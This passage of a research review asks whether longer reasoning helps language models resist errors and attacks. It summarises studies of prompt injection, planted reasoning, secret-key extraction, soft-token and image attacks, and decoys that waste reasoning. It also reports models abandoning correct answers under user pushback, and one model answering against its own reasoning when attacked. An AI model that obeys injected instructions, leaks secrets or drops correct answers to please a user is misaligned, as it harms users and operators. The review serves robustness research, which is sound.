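Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *SIRIS* (2026) tested whether 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could judge if a research recommendation still holds when the simulation behind it contains errors. The models made a choice and then reviewed it. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a gain of 1 point. GPT-6 Astra improved mainly by restoring sound recommendations that it had first rejected.

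This is better than the falling scores of 2023, but the newer models still change some right answers to wrong ones when they review their work. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a separate study by Li (2026), which found that weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose errors were deeper. This need not mean that stronger models are worse at correcting, because they no longer make the easy mistakes and the ones they still make are harder to fix.

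Nobody seems to have repeated Yang and colleagues' recovery test on the strongest commercial models. The original test could not include o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because outsiders had no access to those models' reasoning. People outside the companies that make the leading models of 2026 therefore know little about how easily those models can abandon a bad line of thought.

### Why recovery is hard

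One explanation is that a language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text based on the text so far. If that text is a confident solution to the wrong problem, a likely continuation is more of the same solution. The original question is still there, but a long stretch of reasoning now addresses a different one. This fits the 28 failures in which the 70-billion-parameter model continued in the style of the injected text. It also explains why a single "Wait" can help so much, since in the text a model learned from, the word often comes just before someone reconsiders.

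Checking a solution can be harder than producing one. A route through a maze is easy to check, but to check a long argument, a model may have to follow every step and notice the one that is subtly wrong. Yang and colleagues found that models were much worse at recognising incorrect reasoning than at solving the same problems from scratch. They had told the models not to solve the problems while judging the reasoning, so the result shows only that inspection alone is difficult. A model in ordinary use could solve the problem again and compare the answers.

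The reviewer may also share the error, because it has the same weights as the model that made the error. If a model misunderstands a concept, it will probably misunderstand it again during the review and approve the wrong answer. This explanation fits natural errors best. The other explanations predict trouble even with errors the model didn't make, such as those that researchers inject.

A system might also try to correct itself too often. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that 22% to 35% of reasoning models' self-corrections began with a suspicion, before any visible sign of error. Blind spots require this kind of correction because nothing on the surface looks wrong. But these suspicions had low precision, so the models often tried to correct work that was already right. Apparent self-correction can also be trivial.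 *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that in models of up to 12 billion parameters, it mostly consisted of fixing the format of an answer.

### A fresh start or an outside tool

Someone who defends the third premise could accept all this and say that a system needn't argue itself out of a bad line of thought. Once it knows something is wrong, it can delete the reasoning and start again, or hand the question to a tool.

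Restarting should work well when earlier text is misleading the model. In Yang and colleagues' test, every model could solve most of the problems from scratch, and the larger ones could identify irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly when asked. A separate program could periodically interrupt the model, have it check whether its reasoning addresses the right question, and restart it if not. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a partial restart, in which the model locates the faulty step, deletes everything from that step onward and continues from there. Both methods depend on finding the fault, and the models in Yang and colleagues' test were worst at this when the reasoning addressed the right problem but was wrong.

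A model that answers a question several times from scratch and takes the most common answer doesn't have to find the fault in any of its attempts. When Huang and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, accuracy was 76.7% with one answer, 82.5% with a vote among three and 88.2% with a vote among nine. Three copies debating over two rounds, which also took nine answers, reached only 83.0%. Voting may have worked better than debate because copies that read each other's answers can pull one another towards the same mistake.

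Voting halved the errors, but it cannot remove a blind spot. Suppose a model always gets a share $b$ of problems wrong in the same way, and on the rest makes random slips at a rate $s$. If wrong answers agree with each other, the error rate after a vote among three is

$$b + (1-b)(3s^2 - 2s^3)$$

With $b$ and $s$ both at 5%, a single answer is wrong 9.75% of the time and the vote is wrong about 5.7% of the time. Voting removes most of the slips, but the model still fails on the 5% of problems in its blind spot, however many votes it takes. An attacker would choose problems from that 5%. KataGo is an extreme case, because its network misjudges a ring the same way each time it sees the same position.

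Unlike a fresh start, an outside tool can provide an independent check whose errors differ from the model's. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) measures how much outside information can help. The researchers stopped models just after a confirmed error in a maths solution, then let them continue with either the correct solution or the solution to a different problem in view. The correct solution raised the recovery rate by 59.5 to 70.5 percentage points, depending on the model's size. An unrelated solution did no better than none, so the benefit came from the content.

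Most tools can't supply a correct solution. Often they show only that an answer is wrong, as when a program fails its tests. Huang and colleagues' experiment shows how well models recover with only that information. It used the correct answers to stop a model from revising right answers and let it revise wrong ones up to twice. GPT-4 had got 9 of 200 GSM8K problems wrong and repaired 4. On the commonsense questions, it repaired 7 of 36. It repaired fewer than half of its errors on either task, even though the researchers had in effect identified them for it. GPT-3.5 repaired about a third of its errors on GSM8K and a little over half on the commonsense questions, which are multiple-choice, so a second or third try can succeed by luck. The models are old and the GPT-4 samples small, but the result shows that recovery can fail often even when every error is identified.

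Partial help may also be insufficient. Li and Goyal gave models the opening of a stronger model's correct reasoning on maths problems that they could almost never solve alone. On the problems common to all the tested models, no model solved more than 9.2%. Models solved up to 47.3% of the coding problems, but most of the reasoning they were given for those already contained the answer. A tool that settles the question, such as a short program that counts liberties, should therefore help more than a tool that gives good advice.

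A system can find the right answer too late to use it, as KataGo would have in the last stage of the annotated game. A model can freely discard a paragraph of reasoning, but it can't take back an email or restore every file it deletes. Starting again therefore works better for systems that finish thinking before they act than for agents that act many times during a task.

Tools also bring other people's text into a model's reasoning, and some of it may be hostile. Yang and colleagues tested this with 200 requests for dangerous information. While a model worked on a harmless problem, they inserted one of the requests into its reasoning, along with a short argument that answering it was acceptable. In all three model families, the smallest model gave harmful answers least often. But when the same kind of request was in the user's message, the larger R1-Distill models were more resistant than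 the smaller ones. The researchers point out that models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet search the web and run code while they reason, so an attacker might be able to insert a misleading thought without access to the model itself.

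## Does longer thinking make language models harder to fool?

Noticing a problem and recovering from it are separate abilities, but researchers can test both at once. They attack a reasoning model, give it more and more thinking time, and count how often the attack still succeeds. If the success rate falls towards zero, the model must be noticing the problem, working out the right answer and acting on it, which would support the first three premises. The equivalent experiment on KataGo counted against those premises, since no amount of extra search stopped the ring attack.

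### OpenAI's experiments

In January 2025 OpenAI published *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, in which Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two early versions of its reasoning model o1. They varied how long the models thought by asking for more or less reasoning effort, which is also how developers improve ordinary performance. They did not train the models on the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. Adversarial training, the usual defence, teaches a model to resist attacks its developers already know about. Longer thinking might also work against attacks nobody has foreseen.

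Most of the tests used tasks with answers that anyone can check. In the arithmetic tasks, the model received a problem such as 66 × 53, a block of text written by the attacker, and an instruction at the top to ignore everything in that block. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The researchers did the same with harder problems from MATH, a standard collection of mathematics questions. They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The model got a factual question and a web page containing the answer, and the attacker had added instructions to the page to reply with "COMPROMISED".

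The simplest attack filled the block with examples of earlier problems that had been given the answer the attacker wanted. A stronger attack used a second reasoning model, which could revise its attempt up to 25 times based on how the previous ones had failed. The strongest attack needed access to the model's weights. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, and this attack replaced some of those lists with others, called soft tokens. It chose them by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to make the desired output more likely. People who use a model only through its public interface can't do this, but the test suggests how vulnerable a model could be in the worst case.

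Zaremba and colleagues show most of their results as coloured maps. Thinking time increases from left to right on a logarithmic scale, so each step to the right multiplies it. The attacker's resources, such as prompt length or number of attempts, increase from bottom to top. The colour gives the share of attacks that succeed. Following one row from left to right shows how extra thinking changes the success rate for an attacker of fixed strength.

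On the arithmetic tasks with planted examples, the attacker's success rate at any fixed strength fell towards zero as the model thought longer. On the web pages, it reached zero in most settings. In a more complex browsing test, where the model read a series of web results, the success rate approached zero once thinking time passed a certain level, and planting 256 instructions instead of one made little difference.

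In one transcript, the attacker's block contained 22 examples in which the answer to every multiplication was 42. In its reasoning, o1 considered following the pattern, but noted that the examples were inside the block it had to ignore. It then multiplied 66 by 53 and answered 3,498. The model clearly noticed the misleading pattern and recovered, but the prompt had identified exactly where the untrustworthy text was.

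### Exceptions in the same experiments

Attack success sometimes rose before it fell as models thought longer. One attack aimed to make the model answer with seven times the correct result, which requires solving the problem first, and with very little thinking the model couldn't do that. So a low success rate at very little thinking may mean only that the model wasn't capable of doing what the attacker wanted.

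Soft tokens were much harder to resist. When Zaremba and colleagues put no limit on the tokens' values, the attack soon succeeded almost every time, using values more than a thousand times larger than normal. When they kept the values to a normal size, more thinking helped on nearly all tasks, but an attacker with enough soft tokens still did well at the thinking times they tested.

In one successful attack with unlimited values, the model worked out that the answer to an algebra problem was 259, wrote a reminder to ignore the planted text, confirmed 259 and then answered 42. The researchers had optimised the attack to produce correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, so it is little evidence of how often this happens without an attack. But the argument that longer reasoning makes models harder to fool depends on the answer following from the reasoning, and an attacker with enough access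 can break that link.

Longer thinking didn't help in every case. At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often, on average, in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model got stuck in unproductive loops. They also found that attackers could sometimes make a model think less or waste its thinking, so a high effort setting doesn't guarantee that the model will use that effort well.

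### When the rule is unclear

Zaremba and colleagues distinguish tasks with a checkable answer from requests governed by an ambiguous rule. A multiplication problem has one right answer, so every successful attack is an error that more thinking might catch. In the web-page test, human graders and the automatic grader always agreed on whether the attack had worked.

Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to refuse refunds on worn clothes. This rule doesn't make clear whether a customer who wore a shirt indoors for ten minutes to check the fit should get a refund. An attacker can try different wordings until a request falls into this gap. More thinking helps the chatbot apply the rule to the facts, but it can't settle a case that the rule leaves open. If the chatbot grants the refund, that may not be a mistake, since the shop's owner might have done the same.

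Zaremba and colleagues compare the rule to a law and the model to a judge. They test whether a judge with more time makes fewer mistakes when the law is clear, but don't address how to write good laws. OpenAI's summary of the work treats ambiguous requests as a more important exception than the early rise in attack success. Ambiguity limits the first premise because deliberation can only reach the right answer if there is one.

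### Open models and visible reasoning

OpenAI's models were closed, and the company gave few details of how it had increased their thinking time. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families. They controlled thinking time with budget forcing, which sets a target number of tokens. If the model tries to stop earlier, the method adds the word "Wait" and lets it continue. At the target, the method ends the reasoning and asks for a final answer.

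As the target reasoning length rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the models generally became harder to fool. In the prompt injection test, each prompt contained a main instruction, some data and an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. In a second test, attackers tried to make the model reveal a secret key from its instructions. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 80% with the longest.

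Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to their prompts, which told the models not to follow other instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the models more chances to recall and apply that instruction. The method may also do more than lengthen the reasoning, since Tsui found that the single word "Wait" makes models much more likely to correct an error. On harmful requests, longer thinking gave mixed results in OpenAI's experiments and almost no benefit on the open models.

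All of this assumes that the attacker sees only the final answer. Some developers also show users the reasoning, and anyone who runs an open model can read it. Wu and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful whenever the unwanted content appeared in the reasoning, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, longer thinking made every kind of attack more successful. One 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 resisted about 90% of prompt injections with 100 tokens of reasoning, but fewer than 20% with 16,000.

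They explain the trend with a simple argument. Once unwanted content has appeared, it stays in the text, so the chance that it has appeared can only grow as the text gets longer. If every token carries at least a probability $p$ of being unwanted, the chance of at least one in $L$ tokens is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If each token carries a one in 10,000 risk of disclosing something the model should have withheld, the chance of at least one disclosure is about 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000. The real risk probably varies from step to step, but the calculation shows why long reasoning that usually ends well can still contain a disclosure.

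How much a failure in the visible reasoning matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key is leaked as soon as it appears there. With prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change what the model finally does, so Wu and colleagues consider failures in the reasoning less worrying. Their measure would also count it as a failure if a model worked out a reply to the hidden instruction and then decided to discard it, even though that is what recovery should look like.

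That defence can fail if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call outside software while reasoning, and measured how often planted instructions caused an unsafe call. The share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models couldn't actually use tools, so this is only a rough simulation. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a public competition, people got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

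### Why images are harder

OpenAI's weakest results on tasks with checkable answers came from altered photographs. The test set, Attack-Bard, contains 200 images with small pixel changes optimised to fool Google's Bard chatbot. These images also fooled an image-capable version of o1 46% of the time, and 39% at the longest thinking time shown. The model was right about nine times in ten on the unaltered photographs.

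*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why longer thinking may not help a model that misreads a picture. A model that accepts images has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the language model to reason about. If the encoder misreads the picture, the reasoning starts from a false description. The researchers had three small models describe an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and passed only the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the description was of a person swimming, Claude chose "seashore" with both short and long thinking. When it was of a black duck, Claude chose "drake" both times. The third description was of a black bird that was possibly a duck, and Claude got this wrong with short thinking and right with long thinking.

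Of the three models, LLaVA-v1.5 had undergone no adversarial training, FARE-LLaVA a little and Delta2-LLaVA a lot. McDonald and colleagues proposed that extra computation protects a model to the extent that its training data contained the components of the attacked input. They relate this to compositional generalisation, the ability to understand something new through its familiar parts, such as a new sentence made of known words. A hidden instruction in plain English has familiar parts, even if the whole is odd. Attackers who can use gradients or alter pixels directly can produce inputs whose parts are unlike anything in the training data. The model then cannot reliably follow instructions about those inputs, and thinking about the instructions for longer helps little.

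To test this, the researchers let an attacker with full access to each model adjust an image's pixels, step by step, until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. They varied how far each pixel could change and how many times the prompt repeated a sentence stating the correct answer. The model was supposed to trust that sentence over the image. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed, where more steps mean a more robust model.

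| Model | Training on altered images | Smaller changes, no repeated sentence | Smaller changes, sentence repeated 5 times | Larger changes, no repeated sentence | Larger changes, sentence repeated 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Heavy | Not fooled in 100 steps | Not fooled in 100 steps | 25.4 | 63.2 |

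The results fit the hypothesis. The repeated sentence more than doubled the attacker's work against the model with the most adversarial training and barely affected the one with none. FARE-LLaVA benefited far more from the repetition when the changes were small and the image stayed closer to its training data. However, repeating the right answer in a prompt is a crude substitute for reasoning, and these were not reasoning models.

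McDonald and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly by asking models to describe and think about each Attack-Bard image before choosing a label. Accuracy rose by 9.5 points for FARE-LLaVA and 11 for Delta2-LLaVA, which were adversarially trained, and by 6.5 for LLaVA-v1.5, which was not. On 200 images, that is 19, 22 and 13 more correct answers, so the differences between models are not large. Size did not make up for the lack of adversarial training. Llama-3.2-Vision, with 90 billion parameters, went from 27% to 27.5% on the attacked images, though it gained five points on the unaltered photographs.

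The best evidence comes from InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open model trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues compared the original with a version whose vision encoder they had hardened through light adversarial training. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved accuracy on attacked images only in the hardened version. For example, when shown an altered picture of a weevil, the hardened model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original mentioned it four times, concluded that there was no snout, and answered wrongly.

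The hypothesis is harder to apply than these results suggest, because the researchers had no direct measure of how familiar the parts of an input are. They inferred it from the amount of adversarial training and the size of the pixel changes. Some versions of InternVL with especially strong adversarial training also gained little from thinking, perhaps because the training had already provided most of the possible improvement. If the hypothesis is right, though, there is some reason to expect thinking to help with rings. A large ring is rare, but stones, empty points and neighbours are in every game, so a model that checks a group point by point would be reasoning about familiar parts.

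### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra search at least made KataGo harder to beat, but language models can get worse with more thinking. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, using tasks they designed to bring it out. They tested nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. In some runs they asked for a particular amount of thinking. In others they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

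The simplest task was to count two objects. A prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits you have. With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When R1 chose its own thinking time and the prompt had five distracting statements, its accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. In the transcripts, models focused on the irrelevant numbers, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the numbers.

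One variant made trivial questions look like famous puzzles. For example, a question mentioned a room of *n* people and the probability that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its solution. o3 did better when the researchers added more distracting text, which made the puzzle harder to recognise. Here the models noticed a real resemblance to a known problem, and extra thinking led them further from the right answer.

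Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, but with longer reasoning Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, which are plausible but weaker predictors. The problem largely went away when the researchers showed the model 8 or 16 examples of real students and their grades, which gave it evidence outside its own reasoning to check its assumptions against.

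Results varied a lot between models. On counting questions with irrelevant computer code, o3 improved with more thinking, while Opus 4 fell to about 80%. On logic puzzles that require keeping track of many clues, longer answers were less accurate when models chose their own thinking time, but results were mixed when the researchers requested a length. This difference matters because a model may write more when it is already making mistakes, so the length may be a symptom of the error. The researchers also found little or no decline on standard arithmetic tests and acknowledge that most of their tasks are artificial. Their findings show that longer thinking can make a model easier to distract, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

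### Evidence from 2026

Newer work suggests that allowing a model to think longer often doesn't make it do so. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that switching reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 12.7 points, but raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added at most 2.1 points for any of the four model families it tested. At a medium setting, the models used only 7% to 20% of the tokens available. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a small Qwen model used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Budget forcing does control the length, but *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that long forced reasoning becomes unstable and repetitive. If accuracy stays flat as the limit rises, it can therefore mean that thinking doesn't help, that the model didn't think any longer, or that the extra text was useless.

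According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the length of a model's reasoning makes the most difference on questions that the model sometimes gets right. Easy questions need little thought, and accuracy on the hardest ones stays low at any length. The benefit also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to 500 mathematics problems by length and found that DeepSeek R1 was right 93.3% of the time at moderate lengths and 44.4% in the longest tenth. The newer Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% right in its longest tenth, a few points below its best. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores on the most demanding benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, kept rising well beyond the token limits that evaluators usually set.

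Studies of misleading inputs are less encouraging than those of hard problems. *MMPCBench* (2026) measured whether models point out flaws in the material they receive. On 120 examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the flaw during its reasoning 47.7% of the time at low effort and 53.7% at high effort. It mentioned the flaw in its final answer 39.3% of the time at low effort and 46.7% at high effort. Higher effort improved both rates and narrowed the gap between them, but the model still missed nearly half of the flaws. Raising the token limit at high effort brought no steady improvement.

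Models that notice a prompt injection don't reliably resist it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studied how agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, responded to planted instructions. Without thinking, whether an agent would obey was largely settled by the time it read the instruction. With thinking, agents made more of the decision while reasoning, which gives deliberation a chance to help. But agents discussed the instruction early on in most of the runs where they obeyed it, compared with nearly half of the runs where they resisted. Attackers can also imitate a model's own reasoning. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), this worked in up to half of the attempts, while ordinary injections with the same aims always failed.

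Of these studies, *Thought-Transfer* (2026) examines the flaws most like blind spots, because they were planted through a model's training data and are part of its weights, as a blind spot would be. These flaws either persisted at every thinking budget or faded and then returned as the budget grew.

### The conditions under which thinking has helped

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions a model needs to resist an attack. It must be able to tell apart the parts of its input, such as the user's request and the text of a web page. There must be a rule about which part to obey, the model must know that rule, and it must be able to apply it to cases unlike those in its training. They claim that thinking time helps only with the last condition. In their arithmetic tasks, the prompt supplied the rule and marked the text it applied to.

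The other experiments add further conditions for longer thinking to help. The model has to perceive the input well enough to reason about it, which is why o1 gained so little on altered photographs. The question has to be one the model can answer, but not so easy that extra thought only distracts it. The additional reasoning has to stay on the question, and the answer has to follow from that reasoning. Longer thinking also protects less when a model shows its reasoning or acts before it has finished, because an attacker can benefit from the intermediate steps.

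Several of these conditions would hold for a reasoning model facing a ring in Go, since the position has a right answer, the rules are clear, and the parts are familiar. But no instruction would tell the model which of its own judgements to set aside, and the attack would be part of the position, not a separate piece of hostile text. In the tests where thinking cut the success rate of attacks to nearly zero, the attacker had added something misleading to a problem that the model could already solve.

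## When the attacker adapts to the reasoning

The fourth premise is that a system still notices and recovers from its blind spots when an attacker knows how it reasons and adapts accordingly. OpenAI's experiments on thinking time test this only in part, because most of the attacks targeted the model's answer rather than its reasoning process. An attacker who studies a reasoning model can also target that process by distracting the model, prolonging its reasoning or gradually undermining its conclusions.

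### Why a defence can pass its tests and still fail

Developers often test a defence on a collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. If the defence stops 990 of 1,000 attacks, the resulting 1% success rate applies to an attacker who picks one at random. An attacker who tries them all will find the ten that work, use only those, and succeed close to 100% of the time. Even a defence that stopped all 1,000 could fail, since its developers may have built it with those attacks in mind and nobody has searched for new ones.

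Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tailored their attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12.

In computer security, people usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues want the same standard for language models, and would not call a defence strong if a day's work on a cluster of processors can break it. They also note that surviving an automated attack is weaker evidence of security for a language model than for an image classifier, because simple programs are better than any person at finding altered images that fool a classifier, while skilled people still find attacks on language models that programs miss. The 12 defences they tested were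 mostly additions to a model, such as extra instructions, so the result doesn't show that a model that reasons well would fail in the same way. But it is a good reason to distrust low attack success rates when nobody adapted the attacks to the defence.

KataGo's record before 2022 was a test of this kind, since as far as anyone knew, nobody had deliberately trained an opponent to beat it. The adversary almost always beat the frozen version of KataGo it had trained against but seldom beat other Go programs. The researchers retrained it to face versions of KataGo that had been trained on rings.

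A fair test of the fourth premise would give the attacker the same opportunity against a reasoning model, with a frozen copy and about a million attempts. Very few tests come close. The attacker may not always need that much access, though, because Pelrine used the ring attack by hand against several programs after studying the adversary's games. Training against the exact victim mattered most for finding the weakness.

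### Sentences that don't belong

An attacker can disturb a model's reasoning by adding something irrelevant to the question. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that could follow any mathematics problem and make a model get it wrong. They searched on DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to query than a reasoning model, then tried the altered problems that fooled it on DeepSeek R1. About 20% of them also fooled R1. A check by hand found that only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, so some of these were not real successes.

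The researchers kept three sentences that made sense after any problem: advice about saving money, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. They tested these on 225 problems and counted a problem as a failure if any of the three misled the model. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 reached 8%, nearly three times its usual rate.

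These figures probably overstate the effect, because three sentences give a model three chances to slip. If R1 makes a random error 1.5% of the time, three independent attempts with no added sentence would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time:

$$1 - 0.985^3 \approx 0.044$$

Errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, so the true figure for three plain attempts would be lower, but the comparison is still not like for like. The results for single sentences are more informative. The misleading question doubled R1's error rate, and the advice about saving raised it by 70%. If the results follow the order in which the paper lists the sentences, the remark about cats seems to have left the error rate unchanged, although according to the paper's summary it more than doubles errors. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) tried the cat sentence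 on two small models distilled from R1, using 50 problems from each of two collections. When the models always chose the most likely next token, adding the sentence changed accuracy by no more than two points.

A random fact may therefore do little harm to a reasoning model, while a wrong hint does more. In a much larger experiment, reported in *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single verifiable answer, and made a second version of each by adding a passage of about 37 words that looked relevant but wasn't needed for the solution. The problems were unpublished, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, with and without a request to explain the answer.

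The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Akimitsu sorted the models by whether they reason at length before answering.

| Type of model | Number of models | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with the passage | Loss in points | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
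| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the differences in points lost are small enough to be chance. Reasoning looks better in the last column, which divides the loss by the accuracy without the passage. Models that reason by default lost about a sixth of their right answers, while models with no reasoning mode lost nearly a third. By either measure, the reasoning models were far from immune. The model types also differ in age, size and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

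The wrong answers were hard to spot because, when the models were asked to explain, their answers followed from their written reasoning about as often with the passage (84.6%) as without it (85.9%). The reasoning itself had gone wrong, so a reader who checked only whether it supported the answer would have approved it. Accuracy also fell most on the problems the models had rated as easy. In a separate exercise, the models rated problems as slightly easier with the passage than without it, though that difference may be chance (*p* = 0.071). If it is real, the passage made the problems harder while giving the models less reason to be careful.

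Nobody had adapted these passages to any particular model. An attacker who tried many passages against one model and kept the best would presumably do more damage.

### Making a model think too much

An attack can also succeed while the model answers correctly. Si and colleagues added ten tokens to arithmetic problems, chosen to make the model keep reasoning. On one set of word problems, average reasoning length grew from 169 tokens to 1,531 for one model distilled from R1, and from 574 to 1,914 for another distilled model. Accuracy did not fall, and one model's accuracy on these problems rose from 70% to 92%. The added tokens also lengthened the reasoning of models that had not been used to find them, including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini.

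*OverThink* (2025) describes a version in which the attacker doesn't need to write the question, and instead plants decoy problems in material that a model reads while working for someone else. The model solved the decoys as well, using up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of questions, while its answers stayed as expected. The user would notice little except a delay and a larger bill. Common defences, including filters and rewording the material, were largely ineffective.

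These attacks exploit the behaviour that the second premise requires. If a system thinks longer whenever something looks odd, an attacker can control how long it thinks by making things look odd. A cap on thinking time limits the extra computation, but an attacker can use up that time on decoys and leave less for the real question. No such attack worked on KataGo, which uses a fixed number of search visits for each move whatever its opponent does.

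### Reasoning in hidden states

Long written reasoning is slow and expensive, so some developers are building models that do their intermediate work in a few hidden states, which are lists of numbers inside the network, and write only the answer. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared eight of these models, five that work with text and three that also work with images, with similar models that reason in words.

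An attacker with full access to each text model could add up to five tokens before a problem. On primary-school word problems, the accuracy of CODI, a hidden-state model, fell from 56% to 3.9%. Llama 3.2, which CODI was built from, fell from 40.7% to 25.3% when it reasoned in words, and a small model distilled from R1 fell from 77.3% to 61.4%. The other four hidden-state text models ended below 5%.

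For the image models, Chen and colleagues tested whether the hidden reasoning had any effect by giving a model the original image along with the hidden states it had produced for the attacked version. On one test, the model LVR scored 72% on the original images whether it used its own hidden states, those from the attacked images, or zeros. On the attacked images, it scored 0% in all three cases. The answer seems to have been settled before the reasoning began, so the reasoning could not have corrected the mistake.

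The model that reasoned in words behaved differently, answering 18% of the attacked questions correctly on one of the image tests, and 52% when the researchers gave it the reasoning it had written for the unaltered image. Chen and colleagues suggest that a long written chain gives a model room to revisit an early wrong judgement. That supports the argument from reasoning, but it also means the benefit depends on how the model reasons. The evidence comes from small models, and the one that reasoned in words still lost most of its accuracy on the attacked images. But if developers move to hidden reasoning to save money, some of the protection measured on today's models may be lost.

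### Repeated pushback

A user who disagrees with a model can attack its conclusions without any technical skill. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested whether nine reasoning models would stand by right answers. They used 700 multiple-choice questions on 39 subjects, each with four options. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight follow-up messages in random order. None of the messages contained any evidence:

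- a plain "Are you sure?";
- a statement of disagreement;
- a suggestion that a particular wrong answer was right;
- a complaint that the user had trusted the model and now felt misled;
- an insult;
- a claim to be an expert;
- a claim that most people disagree;
- false agreement, as if the model had already given the wrong answer.

For comparison, they used results for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. Their main score adds up the rounds in which the model was right and gives earlier rounds more weight:

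$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} s_i\,\gamma^i, \qquad 0 < \gamma < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the answer in round $i$ was right and 0 otherwise. Because $\gamma$ is below one half, a wrong answer in one round lowers the score more than wrong answers in all the later rounds together. Eight of the nine reasoning models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the best first answers of all. The improvements were modest, between 0.12 and 0.40 standard deviations. The smallest, DeepSeek R1's, only just reached significance (*p* = 0.046), which is weak evidence given nine comparisons. Most of the reasoning models were also newer than GPT-4o, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

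Average accuracy doesn't show how often a model abandoned a correct answer at least once. The last column below is Li and colleagues' count of conversations in which that happened, divided by the number of questions the model first got right.

| Model | First answers right | Average accuracy after pushback | Right answers abandoned at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 5% |
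| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 6% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52% |

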